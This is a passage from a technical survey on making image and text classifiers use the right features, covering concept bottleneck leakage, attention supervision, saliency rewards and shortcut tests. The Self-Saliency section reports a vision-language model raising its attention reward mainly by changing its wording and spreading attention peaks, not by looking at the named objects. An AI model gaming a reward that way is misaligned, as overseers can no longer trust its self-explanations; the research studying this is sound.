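Hard concepts block information hidden in small differences between scores, but they do not ensure that each yes or no is based on the right evidence. If the concept network outputs yes for webbed feet whenever it detects a lake, the last layer still receives information about the lake. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry more information about a picture than one might expect.

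*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) replaces the linear layer with a method of combining concept scores that drops any score that duplicates another. The list must contain every relevant concept for the method to select the concepts that cause the label. Deleting "water" from the list of a model trained on biased pictures could violate this condition.

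### The newest measurements

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) measured leakage by shuffling the concept information among the training pictures, so that a whale might get the concepts of a bicycle, and retraining each model. On CIFAR-100, a label-free bottleneck reached 64.8% accuracy with the correct CLIP scores and 65.3% with shuffled ones. A hard bottleneck fell from 62.0% to 1.0%, which is chance. The label-free model's accuracy is therefore not evidence that its concepts are meaningful.

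Park also replaced the models' concept values with correct ones. On CIFAR-10, correcting 50 concepts raised the hard model's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% but lowered the label-free model's from 86.7% to 77.8%. The corrections removed information that the label-free model had been using.

A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. It reports 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model scores so low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so it could use the water without any leakage through the concept scores.

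### Why random words can do the job

Yan and colleagues replaced GPT-3's descriptions of birds with random phrases of one to five English words. On CUB, 512 random phrases gave the same accuracy as 512 GPT-3 attributes, and 256 did almost as well, but accuracy dropped sharply with 64. CLIP's vectors had 512 entries, and they suggest that projecting a picture's vector onto that many nearly unrelated directions preserves everything in it. Meaning matters more when the list is short. By choosing attributes for the task, they reached 60.3% accuracy on CUB's 200 species with only 32 attributes.

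Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a theorem that explains why random concepts work. Suppose the picture's vector has *d* entries and each of *k* concepts has a random vector. Take any linear classifier with weights $w$ on the original vector, and build the best linear imitation of it from the concept scores. The average squared error is at most

$$
\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{if }k<d,\qquad\text{and zero if }k\ge d,
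$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the picture vectors in the direction in which they vary most.

The same algebra limits what deletion can achieve. If the remaining concept vectors span the whole space, the vector for "water" is a weighted sum of them. Its score is then the same kind of sum:

$$
s_{\text{water}}(x)=\sum_i a_i\,s_i(x).
$$

Adding $a_i w_{\text{water}}$ to each remaining weight restores the old predictions exactly on every picture. The table with weights of 6 and −5 is a small example, with two scores and two underlying features. A list of 10,000 phrases has far more concepts than CLIP's 512 entries require, so the last layer could probably rebuild the water score even after someone deleted "water" and all its synonyms.

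Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models that use only a few concepts per class, such as five, which makes a deleted score harder to rebuild. Their own model, VLG-CBM, also uses Grounding DINO to look for each concept in the training pictures, which removes suggestions such as "loud music". But *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that information still leaks, because the detector searches each picture only for the concepts listed for that picture's class. If "webbed feet" is only on the waterbird list, no landbird can get that label. The concept score can then come to depend on anything that separates the classes, including water.

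*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) reports a similar finding for CLIP without a bottleneck. Average accuracy was 58.56% with class-specific descriptions and 58.16% when every class was given the same random selection of descriptions. This is weaker evidence of leakage, because the prompts still contained the class names, which could account for most of the accuracy.

### A path around the bottleneck

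A bottleneck often costs accuracy, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a version with a second path, called a residual path:

$$
z=b+\sum_i w_i\,s_i(x)+r(f(x)).
$$

The function $r$ is linear and takes the picture's whole vector as input. After the concept weights are fixed, it is trained to correct the bottleneck's errors. On CIFAR-100, with concepts from example pictures, adding $r$ raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%.

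Deleting "water" from the sum does not change $r$. If $r$ has learned to raise the waterbird score for images with water, it will continue to do so. Refitting $r$ after the deletion can undo the edit completely while the listed concept weight for water stays at zero, because $w_{\text{water}}s_{\text{water}}(x)$ is a linear function of $f(x)$.

On the ten MetaShift tasks, deletion with rescaling raised accuracy by about 9 points without the residual path and about 6 points with it. In the volunteer study, the gains were almost the same, at 9.9 points without the path and 9.4 with it. How much of the deleted concept's effect the path restores depends on what it learned before the edit.

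Havasi and colleagues built a side path that the user can switch off, made of extra yes-or-no concepts without names. When it is off, a small network estimates the unnamed concepts from the named ones instead of from the picture, so the answer depends on the named concepts alone. The difference in accuracy with the path on and off shows how much the named concepts leave out. After a deletion, switching off the side path would at least close this route.

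### Training a model away from listed attributes

Tian and colleagues delete concept names and also train the model not to confuse an object with its usual surroundings. They started with methods that adapt CLIP to a new task using 16 pictures per class and written attributes. Shortcuts made up less than 7% of the attributes. Removing them by hand raised one method's average accuracy on classes it had not trained on from 65.3% to 67.7%, and another's from 66.1% to 67.7%. Telling the language model to focus on the object itself reduced the share of shortcuts only from 6.1% to 5.8%.

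The automatic version, Spurious Attribute Probing, shows training pictures to GPT-4V, which lists every attribute it sees and marks which ones are part of the object. A concept bottleneck then learns a weight for each attribute. An attribute that is not part of the object counts as spurious if its weight is at least as large as the smallest weight of a real part. This separates surroundings that influence the prediction from those that have little effect, although leakage could distort the weights.

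The training step, Spurious Attribute Shielding, treats each spurious attribute as a class of its own. If streetlights are a shortcut for vehicles, Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produces pictures of streetlights. CLIP then has to tell "vehicle" from "streetlight", as well as doing its original task. For a picture $x$ whose correct label is $y$, the extra loss is

$$
-\log\frac{e^{s(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s(x,j)/\tau}},
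$$

where $s$ is CLIP's similarity between picture and text, τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count, and *j* runs over the real class and its spurious attributes. If a picture of a streetlight is equally similar to "vehicle" and "streetlight", with no other attributes, the loss is 0.69. It falls as the picture becomes more similar to "streetlight" than to "vehicle".

Tian and colleagues tested the effect on shortcuts by removing test pictures that resembled the identified attributes. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of PromptSRC, one of the adaptation methods, before and after adding the extra training.

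| Collection | All test pictures | Pictures without the attributes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.5 → 73.8 | 63.1 → 68.6 |
| Pets | 87.5 → 88.3 | 74.1 → 77.2 |
| Aircraft | 39.7 → 39.5 | 21.4 → 26.4 |

The gains are larger where the shortcut is missing, as expected if the model relies on it less. The extra pictures alone don't seem to explain the gains. When the researchers counted more of the surroundings as spurious, which added more classes and pictures, average accuracy on new classes fell from 77.4% to 76.2%. The full procedure lengthened one training run from 3 hours 29 minutes to 4 hours 56 minutes. When it was applied only to the tenth of the classes for which the model relied most on shortcuts, the run took 3 hours 38 minutes and kept most of the gain.

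The loss still permits some reliance on the surroundings. For waterbirds, it would require a picture of an empty lake to be more similar to "lake" than to "waterbird". But the picture could still be more similar to "waterbird" than to "landbird", and the model uses that comparison to classify a bird whose shape is unclear.

### What a weight of zero guarantees

In a bottleneck without a residual path, a weight of zero guarantees that the deleted score can't affect the class score on any picture, however unusual. A gradient penalty offers no such guarantee away from the training pictures. But the guarantee concerns the score, and replacing the lake behind a bird can change every score at once. The total effect on $z$ is

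$$
\Delta z=\sum_i w_i\,\Delta s_i.
$$

Deletion removes one term from this sum. In the example with the leaking score for webbed feet, replacing the lake with a forest lowers $z$ by 3.0 in the original model, 2.4 from the water score and 0.6 from webbed feet. Deleting the water score leaves the drop of 0.6, and rescaling doubles it to 1.2. None of this is visible in the names or the weights, so a developer has to change the background and see whether the answer changes.

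## Constraints on models that read or write text

A written instruction can guide an image classifier only after CLIP or a segmenter turns it into a map of pixels. When the input is text, software can search it for the instruction's words. This makes it much easier to satisfy the second of the four premises, that the guidance map locates the right features, but it doesn't help with the other three.

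### Attention targets from written explanations

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. These classifiers often learn to guess the label from the second sentence alone. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) tries to counter such shortcuts with e-SNLI, a dataset in which crowd workers explained the correct label of about 550,000 sentence pairs.

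One pair is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The worker's explanation of the contradiction is "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". Software marks each word of the pair that also appears in the explanation, except very common words such as "a". It marks "dog" and "swims" in the first sentence, and "dog" and "sleeping" in the second. Each of these four words gets a target of 0.25, and all other words get zero.

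The classifier is BERT, a language model that is small by current standards. It predicts from the vector of a special token at the start of the input. In the last layer, several attention heads each compute their own set of attention weights for this token. The loss pulls some of these weights towards the targets:

$$
L=L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i (a_{hi}-d_i)^2 .
$$

Here $a_{hi}$ is the weight that head *h* gives to word *i*, $d_i$ is the target weight for that word, and *H* is the number of supervised heads. In the dog example, a head that puts all its weight on a full stop adds 1.25 to the inner sum, while one that matches the targets adds nothing. Supervising three heads worked best.

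The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over 25 runs. Only the first test set comes from the same source as the training data without further selection.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI-hard, where the second sentence alone misleads | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 |
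| HANS, where simple rules about syntax fail | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI, written to be difficult | 31.81 | 31.41 |

The gains are small, but they seem to depend on which words the explanations mark. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets within each sentence, accuracy fell below that of ordinary training, to 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on SNLI-hard. Supervision also moved attention towards the first sentence, which a classifier has to read to avoid the shortcut. Even in the layer below the supervised one, the first sentence's share of attention rose from 31.1% to 54.2%. Because researchers dispute whether attention explains a model's predictions, the accuracy on SNLI-hard is better evidence than these shares.

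### Rules about words and their interactions

Matching words discards most of an explanation's content. The targets for the dog example include "sleeping" and "swims" but not the reason they matter, which is that a dog can't do both at once. In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) keep more of the explanation by parsing it into a logical rule.

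REMOTE adapts a trained classifier to a new source of text. Annotators look at heat maps of its predictions on the new text and describe what is wrong. For example, a sentiment classifier labeled "They prove more distressing than attractive" positive and gave "distressing" a low score. The annotator described a negative word followed by "than" and a positive word, and advised raising the negative word's score. The resulting rule also matched "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining", so it applied the same advice to "depressing" and labeled the sentence negative.

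With φ for attribution scores, the loss is

$$
L=L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\Big[\sum_p\big(\varphi(p)-t_p\big)^2+\sum_{p,q}\big(\varphi(p,q)-\tau_{pq}\big)^2\Big],
\qquad \varphi(p,q)=\varphi(p)-\varphi_{-q}(p).
$$

The targets $t_p$ and $\tau_{pq}$ are 1 if the annotator wants a higher score and 0 if they want a lower one. The interaction $\varphi(p,q)$ is phrase *p*'s score minus its score when phrase *q* is masked. If "distressing" contributes 0.6 to "negative" in the full sentence but only 0.2 when "than attractive" is masked, the interaction is 0.4.

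One of the study's two attribution methods erases a phrase and measures how much the output changes, averaged over different neighbouring words. A penalty on this score acts directly on how much the model relies on the phrase, at least in sentences that the rules match.

The table gives F1 scores on the new text for a large version of BERT. "Ordinary labels" is the best result from labels that annotators could have written in the time they spent on explanations.

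| Old text → new text | Before | Ordinary labels | Attribution advice only | Advice and rule-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval → Gab (hate speech) | 31.4 | 43.3 | 37.5 | 46.1 |
| Stormfront → Gab (hate speech) | 41.9 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 52.2 |
| Amazon music → film reviews (sentiment) | 87.7 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.3 |

The result in the first row took only 34 explanations and 80 minutes of work. Most of the improvement probably came from the labels that the rules produced. With a smaller BERT, these labels alone raised F1 from 29.5 to 45.1, and adding the attribution advice raised it only to 46.6.

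The advice had a clearer effect on bias. Yao and colleagues measured how much the false-alarm rate changed when template sentences mentioned particular identity groups, and added up the differences. The advice alone reduced this total for both hate-speech tasks and both language models in the main comparison, in one case from 124.3 to 55.5, so it changed the models' output as well as their heat maps. Adding the rule-made labels sometimes reversed the reduction. For RoBERTa, another language model, the total on the HatEval task fell from 61.6 to 15.9 with advice alone but rose to 97.8 with both advice and labels.

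### Supervising one layer and checking the others

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested whether attention supervision makes a classifier rely more on the marked words. They trained sentiment classifiers and examined them with attribution methods that the loss did not supervise, including DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through all the layers.

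Each map score in the table is the percentage probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one. The method in the last row supervises attention combined across all layers and forces the explanation loss close to its minimum.

| Training | Last-layer attention | DecompX | F1, same source | F1, Yelp | F1, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 83.9 |
| Last-layer attention supervised | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 95.1 | 84.1 |
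| All layers supervised, loss forced down | 63.2 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.4 |

Supervising the last layer greatly changed its attention map but left the DecompX attributions almost unchanged. The classifier could still use unmarked words in its lower layers, where the loss did not apply. It also did slightly better on text from other sources, but Ferreira and colleagues attribute this partly to fewer bad training runs. This is also a reason for caution about the gains on natural language inference, since accuracy and the attention map can both improve without one causing the other.

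Supervising all layers did change the other maps, but accuracy fell on every source. The training data had no planted shortcut for the supervision to correct, and the heuristic that chose the marked words may have left out useful context, so the drop doesn't show that relying on the right words is harmful.

### Naming the right feature in the input

The alternative to a penalty is to give the model the explanation to read. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) tests this with an artificial counting task. Each input is a list of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one integer appears more often than another. The first integer, the index, stands for two pairs of integers, and the second integer determines which pair to compare. For example, index 962 stands for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27). If the second integer is 1, the label is 1 when there are more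 80s than 40s.

The explanation lists the index and both pairs. With 5,000 training examples, RoBERTa reached about 62% accuracy without explanations and over 98% when it could retrieve explanations from earlier examples with the same index.

Hase and Bansal then turned the other pair into a shortcut. In the training data, 80s outnumbered 40s exactly when 17s outnumbered 27s, but in the test data the two comparisons agreed only half the time. The explanation now named only the pair that determined the label. Accuracy was still only about 75%. A model that answered 1 whenever either comparison held would get this score, because it would always be right when the two agreed and right half the time when they didn't.

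A person would read "80, 40" at the end of the list as an instruction to count those numbers. For the model, they are two more integers in the list, and adding one of each doesn't change which is more common. It has to learn what the added numbers mean from the training examples. When both pairs always agree, a model that ignores the explanation makes no extra mistakes, so training doesn't favor learning this.

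That can't be the only reason, because naming the right pair also failed when the two pairs were uncorrelated in training. In that case, listing both pairs gave over 99% accuracy. Hase and Bansal suggest that the shorter explanation blended into the list, but it is unclear why the longer one was so much easier to use.

The model read these explanations as input. With a penalty, the programmer instead decides in advance how the explanation changes the loss. A penalty on using the 17s and 27s would distinguish between the two rules even if they fitted every training label equally well. The experiment therefore shows that text that names the right feature can have no effect if the model hasn't learned how to use such text, but it doesn't show that penalties fail. Current language models learn to follow instructions before anyone gives them a particular task, so they might do better than RoBERTa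 did.

Hase and Bansal also found no significant benefit from retrieving explanations on three existing datasets, including e-SNLI. On the full e-SNLI training set, accuracy rose by 0.35 points, with a margin of error of 0.79. Stacey and colleagues got a similar gain of 0.40 points from the same dataset, but they averaged over 25 runs. The two studies may therefore differ more in precision than in how much the explanations helped.

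### Saliency-R1: following the picture through the reasoning

Many vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question about a picture. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when the picture regions that influence this reasoning fall inside a box people marked as relevant to the question.

Their saliency map estimates how much each patch of the picture directly raises the score of each word in the answer. To include the reasoning, it multiplies two sets of attention weights, those from reasoning words to the picture and those from the answer to the reasoning words:

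$$
\tilde a_v=\sum_t a_{t\to v}\,a_{\text{answer}\to t}.
$$

Suppose the question is about a book's title. One reasoning word gives the title a weight of 0.3 and the background 0.1, and a second gives the title 0.1 and the background 0.3. If the answer gives the first word a weight of 0.5 and the second 0.1, the title gets 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16 and the background gets 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. If both patches pass on equally useful information, two thirds of the map falls on the title. The reward is this share, which is one minus the energy loss used for image classifiers.

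Training uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, and the update makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Correct answers and the required format also earn rewards. The training set has about 8,000 questions with boxes.

The table shows how well the maps of a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, matched the boxes on held-out questions, in per cent.

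| Training | Share of the map inside the box | Highest point inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO without the saliency reward | 25.3 | 32.6 |
| Saliency-R1 | 30.1 | 38.6 |

More than half of the improvement in the share of the map inside the box came without any reward for it. After the full training, 70% of the map still lay outside the box.

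The saliency reward raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points over the same training without it. The largest gain over the original model was on SalBench, a test of noticing visually obvious differences, where accuracy rose from 49.1% to 63.7%. Fine-tuning alone raised it to 57.1%. A version trained with only the saliency reward came within 0.6 points of the full method's average, although it received no reward for correct answers. This is not very surprising, because a box around the relevant region provides much of the information in the answer.

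Gong and colleagues checked the fidelity of their map. When they deleted the 5% of the picture with the highest scores on the map, the model's confidence in its original answer fell further than it did with six other kinds of map. But they ran this test on a model without saliency training, so it supports the third premise but not the fourth. The map also leaves out indirect routes, such as when information passes from the picture into the words of the question and then into the answer.

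### Self-Saliency: the model's own words as the specification

Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, object that a fixed box favours one way of reasoning when others might also reach the right answer. Their method, Self-Saliency, which they published in October 2026, takes the target region from whatever the model has just written:

1. Software splits the reasoning into sentences, and a small classifier keeps those that describe the picture, such as "there is a red car on the left".
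2. Grounding DINO draws boxes around the objects that each sentence mentions.
3. Two of the model's attention heads supply a map, averaged over the words of the sentence.
4. The model earns a reward for attention inside the boxes.

For a sentence *s* whose boxes cover the patches $u_s$, the score is

$$
\phi(s)=\frac{\text{mean attention over the patches in }u_s}{\text{highest attention on any patch of the picture}}.
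$$

The reward is the average score over the kept sentences, and GRPO combines it with rewards for format and correct answers. The two heads, both in layer 22 of 36, are the ones whose scores correlated best with correct answers in the original model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

Berger and colleagues compared several sources for the target region on 25 benchmarks. All versions in the table started from the same fine-tuned model. The version with human-marked boxes is their rerun of Saliency-R1, so it also uses a different saliency map.

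| Target region | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None (no attention reward) | 63.5 |
| Rectangle in the centre of the picture | 63.4 |
| Objects named in the question | 63.3 |
| Human-marked boxes | 63.6 |
| Objects named in each reasoning step | 64.3 |

Self-Saliency beat training without an attention reward on 16 of the 25 benchmarks. Its largest gains were 4.9 points on SalBench and 4.0 on MathVision, a set of math problems with diagrams. On HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, it scored 55.7%, the lowest of the seven systems in the main comparison and below the original model's 63.2%. The error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs, so its average lead of 0.8 points is modest evidence of an improvement.

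### Changing the words to fit the attention

A model can increase this reward by attending to what it mentions or by mentioning what it already attends to. To separate these effects, Berger and colleagues compared the model before and after training with the attention reward. When each version wrote its own reasoning, the average response fell from 230 to 150 tokens after training, and the sentences referred to larger regions of the picture. They then ran both versions on the same 200 pieces of reasoning, half from each version, so any remaining difference had to come from attention.

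| Attention inside the boxes, same text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewarded heads | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| All heads in layer 22 | 61.2% | 62.1% |

The share did not change in the heads that determined the reward. Across the whole layer it rose by 0.9 percentage points, a small but statistically clear increase. Berger and colleagues conclude that the model mainly adapted its wording but also shifted its attention more broadly.

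To see why this helps, suppose the model gives the four patches of a picture attention of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a cup is in the last patch.

| What the sentence mentions | Patches inside the box | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The cup | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| The table with the cup on it | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 |
| The whole room | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.63 |

The attention is the same in every row, but the vaguest sentence gets the highest score. The reward for correct answers limits this advantage, because a question about the cup is hard to answer without mentioning the cup.

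The score can also rise without the object getting more attention, if the highest attention in the picture falls. In the original model, attention tends to concentrate in the corners, and one corner patch received 6.6 times its proportional share. After training, the two rewarded heads had spread out this peak, moving much of the attention to the rest of the border and less of it to the centre. When Berger and colleagues divided by the average attention instead of the highest, the mean benchmark score was 63.2, slightly below the score for training without an attention reward.

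GRPO itself favours changes in wording. It uses the reward only to determine which responses to make more likely, and does not calculate how a change in the attention weights would affect the score. Its updates can still change attention, because they alter some of the weights that produce it, but only as a side effect. The penalties on image classifiers, by contrast, differentiate the map directly.

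When training can change both a model's attention and its written explanation, closer agreement between them doesn't show which one changed. The agreement may still be useful, because a model that has learned to mention what it already attends to may give a more accurate account of itself, provided that its attention reflects what it relies on. But its decision rule need not have changed, and its explanation no longer specifies independently what it should use. Suppose such a model writes "there is a lake behind the bird" and concludes that the bird is a waterbird. If its attention is on the lake, it earns the saliency reward, and on the 100% version of Waterbirds it would also earn the reward for a correct answer on every training picture. With a fixed prompt such as "a photo of a bird", attention to the lake would count as an error, because training can't change the prompt.

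## Experiments on whether the decision rule changes

A penalty has changed a classifier's decision rule if the classifier now responds differently to the shortcut. Researchers can test this by randomising the shortcut so that it no longer predicts the label, removing it, or showing it without the object. The table gives the accuracy that five imaginary bird classifiers would reach on such pictures if the two classes were equally common.

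| What the classifier uses | Background randomised | Background removed | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Both, and the bird wins a conflict | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both, and the background wins a conflict | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Background only | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No column separates all five, so a convincing experiment needs more than one of these tests. A better-looking attribution map can't replace the tests, because the penalty acts on the map itself. For example, the network with the flat step used only the background, yet its gradient map was blank there.

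Even if the outputs really change, the instruction may not be the cause, because an extra loss term can disturb training in a way that happens to weaken the shortcut. Ruling this out requires a comparison with masks that mark meaningless regions.

### Chest X-rays with and without corrected maps

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) expected better saliency maps to accompany better generalisation. They trained networks with masks, then tested them without masks on data where the shortcut's correlation with the label was reversed.

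The synthetic pictures contain one or two crosses, and the position of a small box in a bottom corner indicates the class. In the test set, the box is in the wrong corner. An ordinary network got an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of pictures from different classes the wrong way round. Penalties on input gradients stopped the network from learning the box rule, although training was unstable. Maps and accuracy mostly improved together. The exception was a network trained only on pictures with scrambled pixels around the crosses, which generalised well even though its map still highlighted the box.

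The medical tasks were to detect an enlarged heart and to detect pneumonia. In the heart task, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two X-ray collections, compared with 10% of the sick patients in the test set. The masks excluded the edges of the image because earlier networks had seemed to use the patient's shoulder. In the pneumonia task, the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam entered the patient from the front or the back, and the masks were boxes around the signs of disease.

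Besides the 2017 gradient penalty, Viviano and colleagues tested GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. Their own method, ActDiff, compares the network's internal representation $o$ of the full picture $x$ with that of a copy $x_{\text{masked}}$ in which everything outside the mask is scrambled:

$$
L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\rVert_2.
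$$

An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two representations apart and trains the classifier to prevent this. The table gives the test AUC and the overlap (intersection over union) between the input-gradient map and the mask.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
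| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled pictures only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The model with the highest AUC on each task had a slightly worse map than the ordinary network. Viviano and colleagues also found no strong link between overlap and AUC across individual training runs on the medical data. Better generalisation therefore doesn't require a corrected map.

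The pneumonia gains are weak evidence that the networks learned to recognize pneumonia. The ordinary network's AUC is far below 0.5 because its shortcut has reversed, so a network could reach 0.5 just by ignoring the beam's direction, without learning anything about pneumonia. GradMask's AUC of 0.49 is no evidence that its network did more than this. Training on scrambled pictures may not have taught the network much about pneumonia either, since it gave an AUC of 0.50 on a version of the data without the shortcut, compared with 0.76 for ordinary training.

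ActDiff's 0.68 is clearly better than chance, but its cause is uncertain. When Viviano and colleagues allowed much smaller values of λ, the search selected a λ of about $10^{-12}$, which should have almost no effect, yet the AUC was 0.71. The learning rate was also nearly 600 times lower than the ordinary network's, but this probably doesn't explain the gain, because the ordinary network's search covered similarly low rates. Viviano and colleagues suspect that even a tiny λ has a strong effect when the boxes are small.

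They also point out that a network can learn a feature inside the mask and respond to it outside, and that a shortcut can lie inside the mask. For example, if two hospitals' scanners produce different contrast, the difference affects the heart as well as the shoulder, so no mask can remove it while keeping the heart visible.

### Irrelevant regions that help just as much

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran the comparison with meaningless regions. They studied models that answer questions about pictures (visual question answering, or VQA). The shortcut is in the questions, since "no" is the more common answer to yes-or-no questions in the training data, while "yes" is more common in the test data.

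Two methods are meant to make such models use the picture. HINT trains the model so that its gradients rank image regions in the same order as people do. SCR penalises the model if the correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on the most important one. HINT took its regions from people's mouse movements over a blurred picture, and SCR took its regions from people's written explanations of the answers. Shrestha and colleagues then reversed the importance scores or replaced them with random numbers.

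| Regions marked as important | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant ones | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant ones | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random ones | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random ones, changed every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Models trained with relevant regions and models trained with meaningless regions were also either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions.

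Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss works as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely, so the model relies less on which answers were common. The gains are consistent with this explanation. With HINT, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% on yes-or-no questions, but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions about numbers, which require finding and counting objects.

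To test the account, they replaced both methods with a loss that uses no regions and treats every possible answer as wrong. With $p$ for the model's scores, $a$ for the correct answers and BCE for the cross-entropy of separate yes-or-no predictions,

$$
L=\text{BCE}(p,a)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(p,0).
$$

This reached 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions and 48.2% when applied to all of them. The second result is curious because the loss would not change the answers of a perfectly trained model. If an answer is correct with frequency $q$ for a given input, the loss is lowest at $p=q/(1+\lambda)$, so such a model would shrink all its scores by the same factor. The gain must come from how the loss alters training before the model reaches that minimum.

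Shrestha and colleagues also cite the drop in training accuracy, from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%, as evidence that the models don't use the picture properly. This is much weaker evidence than the comparison with random regions, because a model that stops using a useful shortcut should lose training accuracy even if it has learned to use the right part of the picture.

But we can learn little from the experiment about what happens when a map does change, because these maps hardly changed. With HINT, the rank correlation between the model's gradients and people's importance scores rose from 0.01 to 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement. Only about 30% of HINT's correct answers depended most on one of the three most relevant regions.

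### A method that needs the right regions

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) repeated the comparison with a method that combines four terms. These train the model to answer from the important regions alone, to be uncertain without them, to give unimportant regions low attribution, and to make its attribution map match people's. The table gives percentage accuracy on questions where the usual answers have changed. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes, and the other two datasets contain photographs.

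| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random regions | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

Here the right regions helped and random ones did harm, so general regularisation can't explain the gain. On CLEVR-XAI, the term that matches the maps added 4.8 points by itself, slightly more than training on the important regions alone (4.1). Constraining an explanation can therefore change a model's answers. The full method gave the highest accuracy but lowered the rank correlation between the model's map and people's maps from 0.29 to 0.23.

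Ying and colleagues attribute the loose connection to differences in fidelity, meaning how well a map predicts the effect of deleting or keeping regions. They grouped predictions by the fidelity of their maps. Among the most faithful maps, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time when its map agreed best with people's maps, and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful maps, agreement with people's maps was essentially unrelated to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the third premise, that the map tracks what the model relies on, were necessary.

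They also tested the models' behaviour by hiding regions. Accuracy with only the important regions visible rose from 48.8% to 76.7%. Across many models, however, such tests did not improve predictions of accuracy on the changed questions. Ordinary accuracy alone correlated with it at 0.86, and adding the tests gave 0.85. A behavioural test has to vary the shortcut in question. These tests changed only the picture, while the shortcut was in the wording of the questions, which is one likely reason they did not help.

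### Clothes on photographs

Dembinsky and colleagues ran the most direct test of the whole argument. They pasted small greyscale pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name which of ten kinds of garment each one showed. The shortcut was a coloured square in the top left corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole picture. It matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures, and another version had no shortcut.

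They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet. Each of the four terms from VisFIS was tested separately:

| Objective | What it adds to the loss |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Cross-entropy on a copy that shows only the garment |
| Uncertainty | A penalty for confident answers on a copy with the garment covered |
| Invariance | The share of the input-gradient map outside the garment |
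| Alignment | One minus the cosine similarity between the map and the garment's outline |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the network's input, while Invariance and Alignment constrain its explanation. The masks follow the garments exactly, so a failure can't be due to errors in locating the object.

Sufficiency raised accuracy on pictures with a random shortcut by up to 4.8 points on average, while the attribution penalties raised it by at most 1.6 points. The order was reversed for the plausibility of the maps, which Invariance and Alignment improved most, raising the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average.

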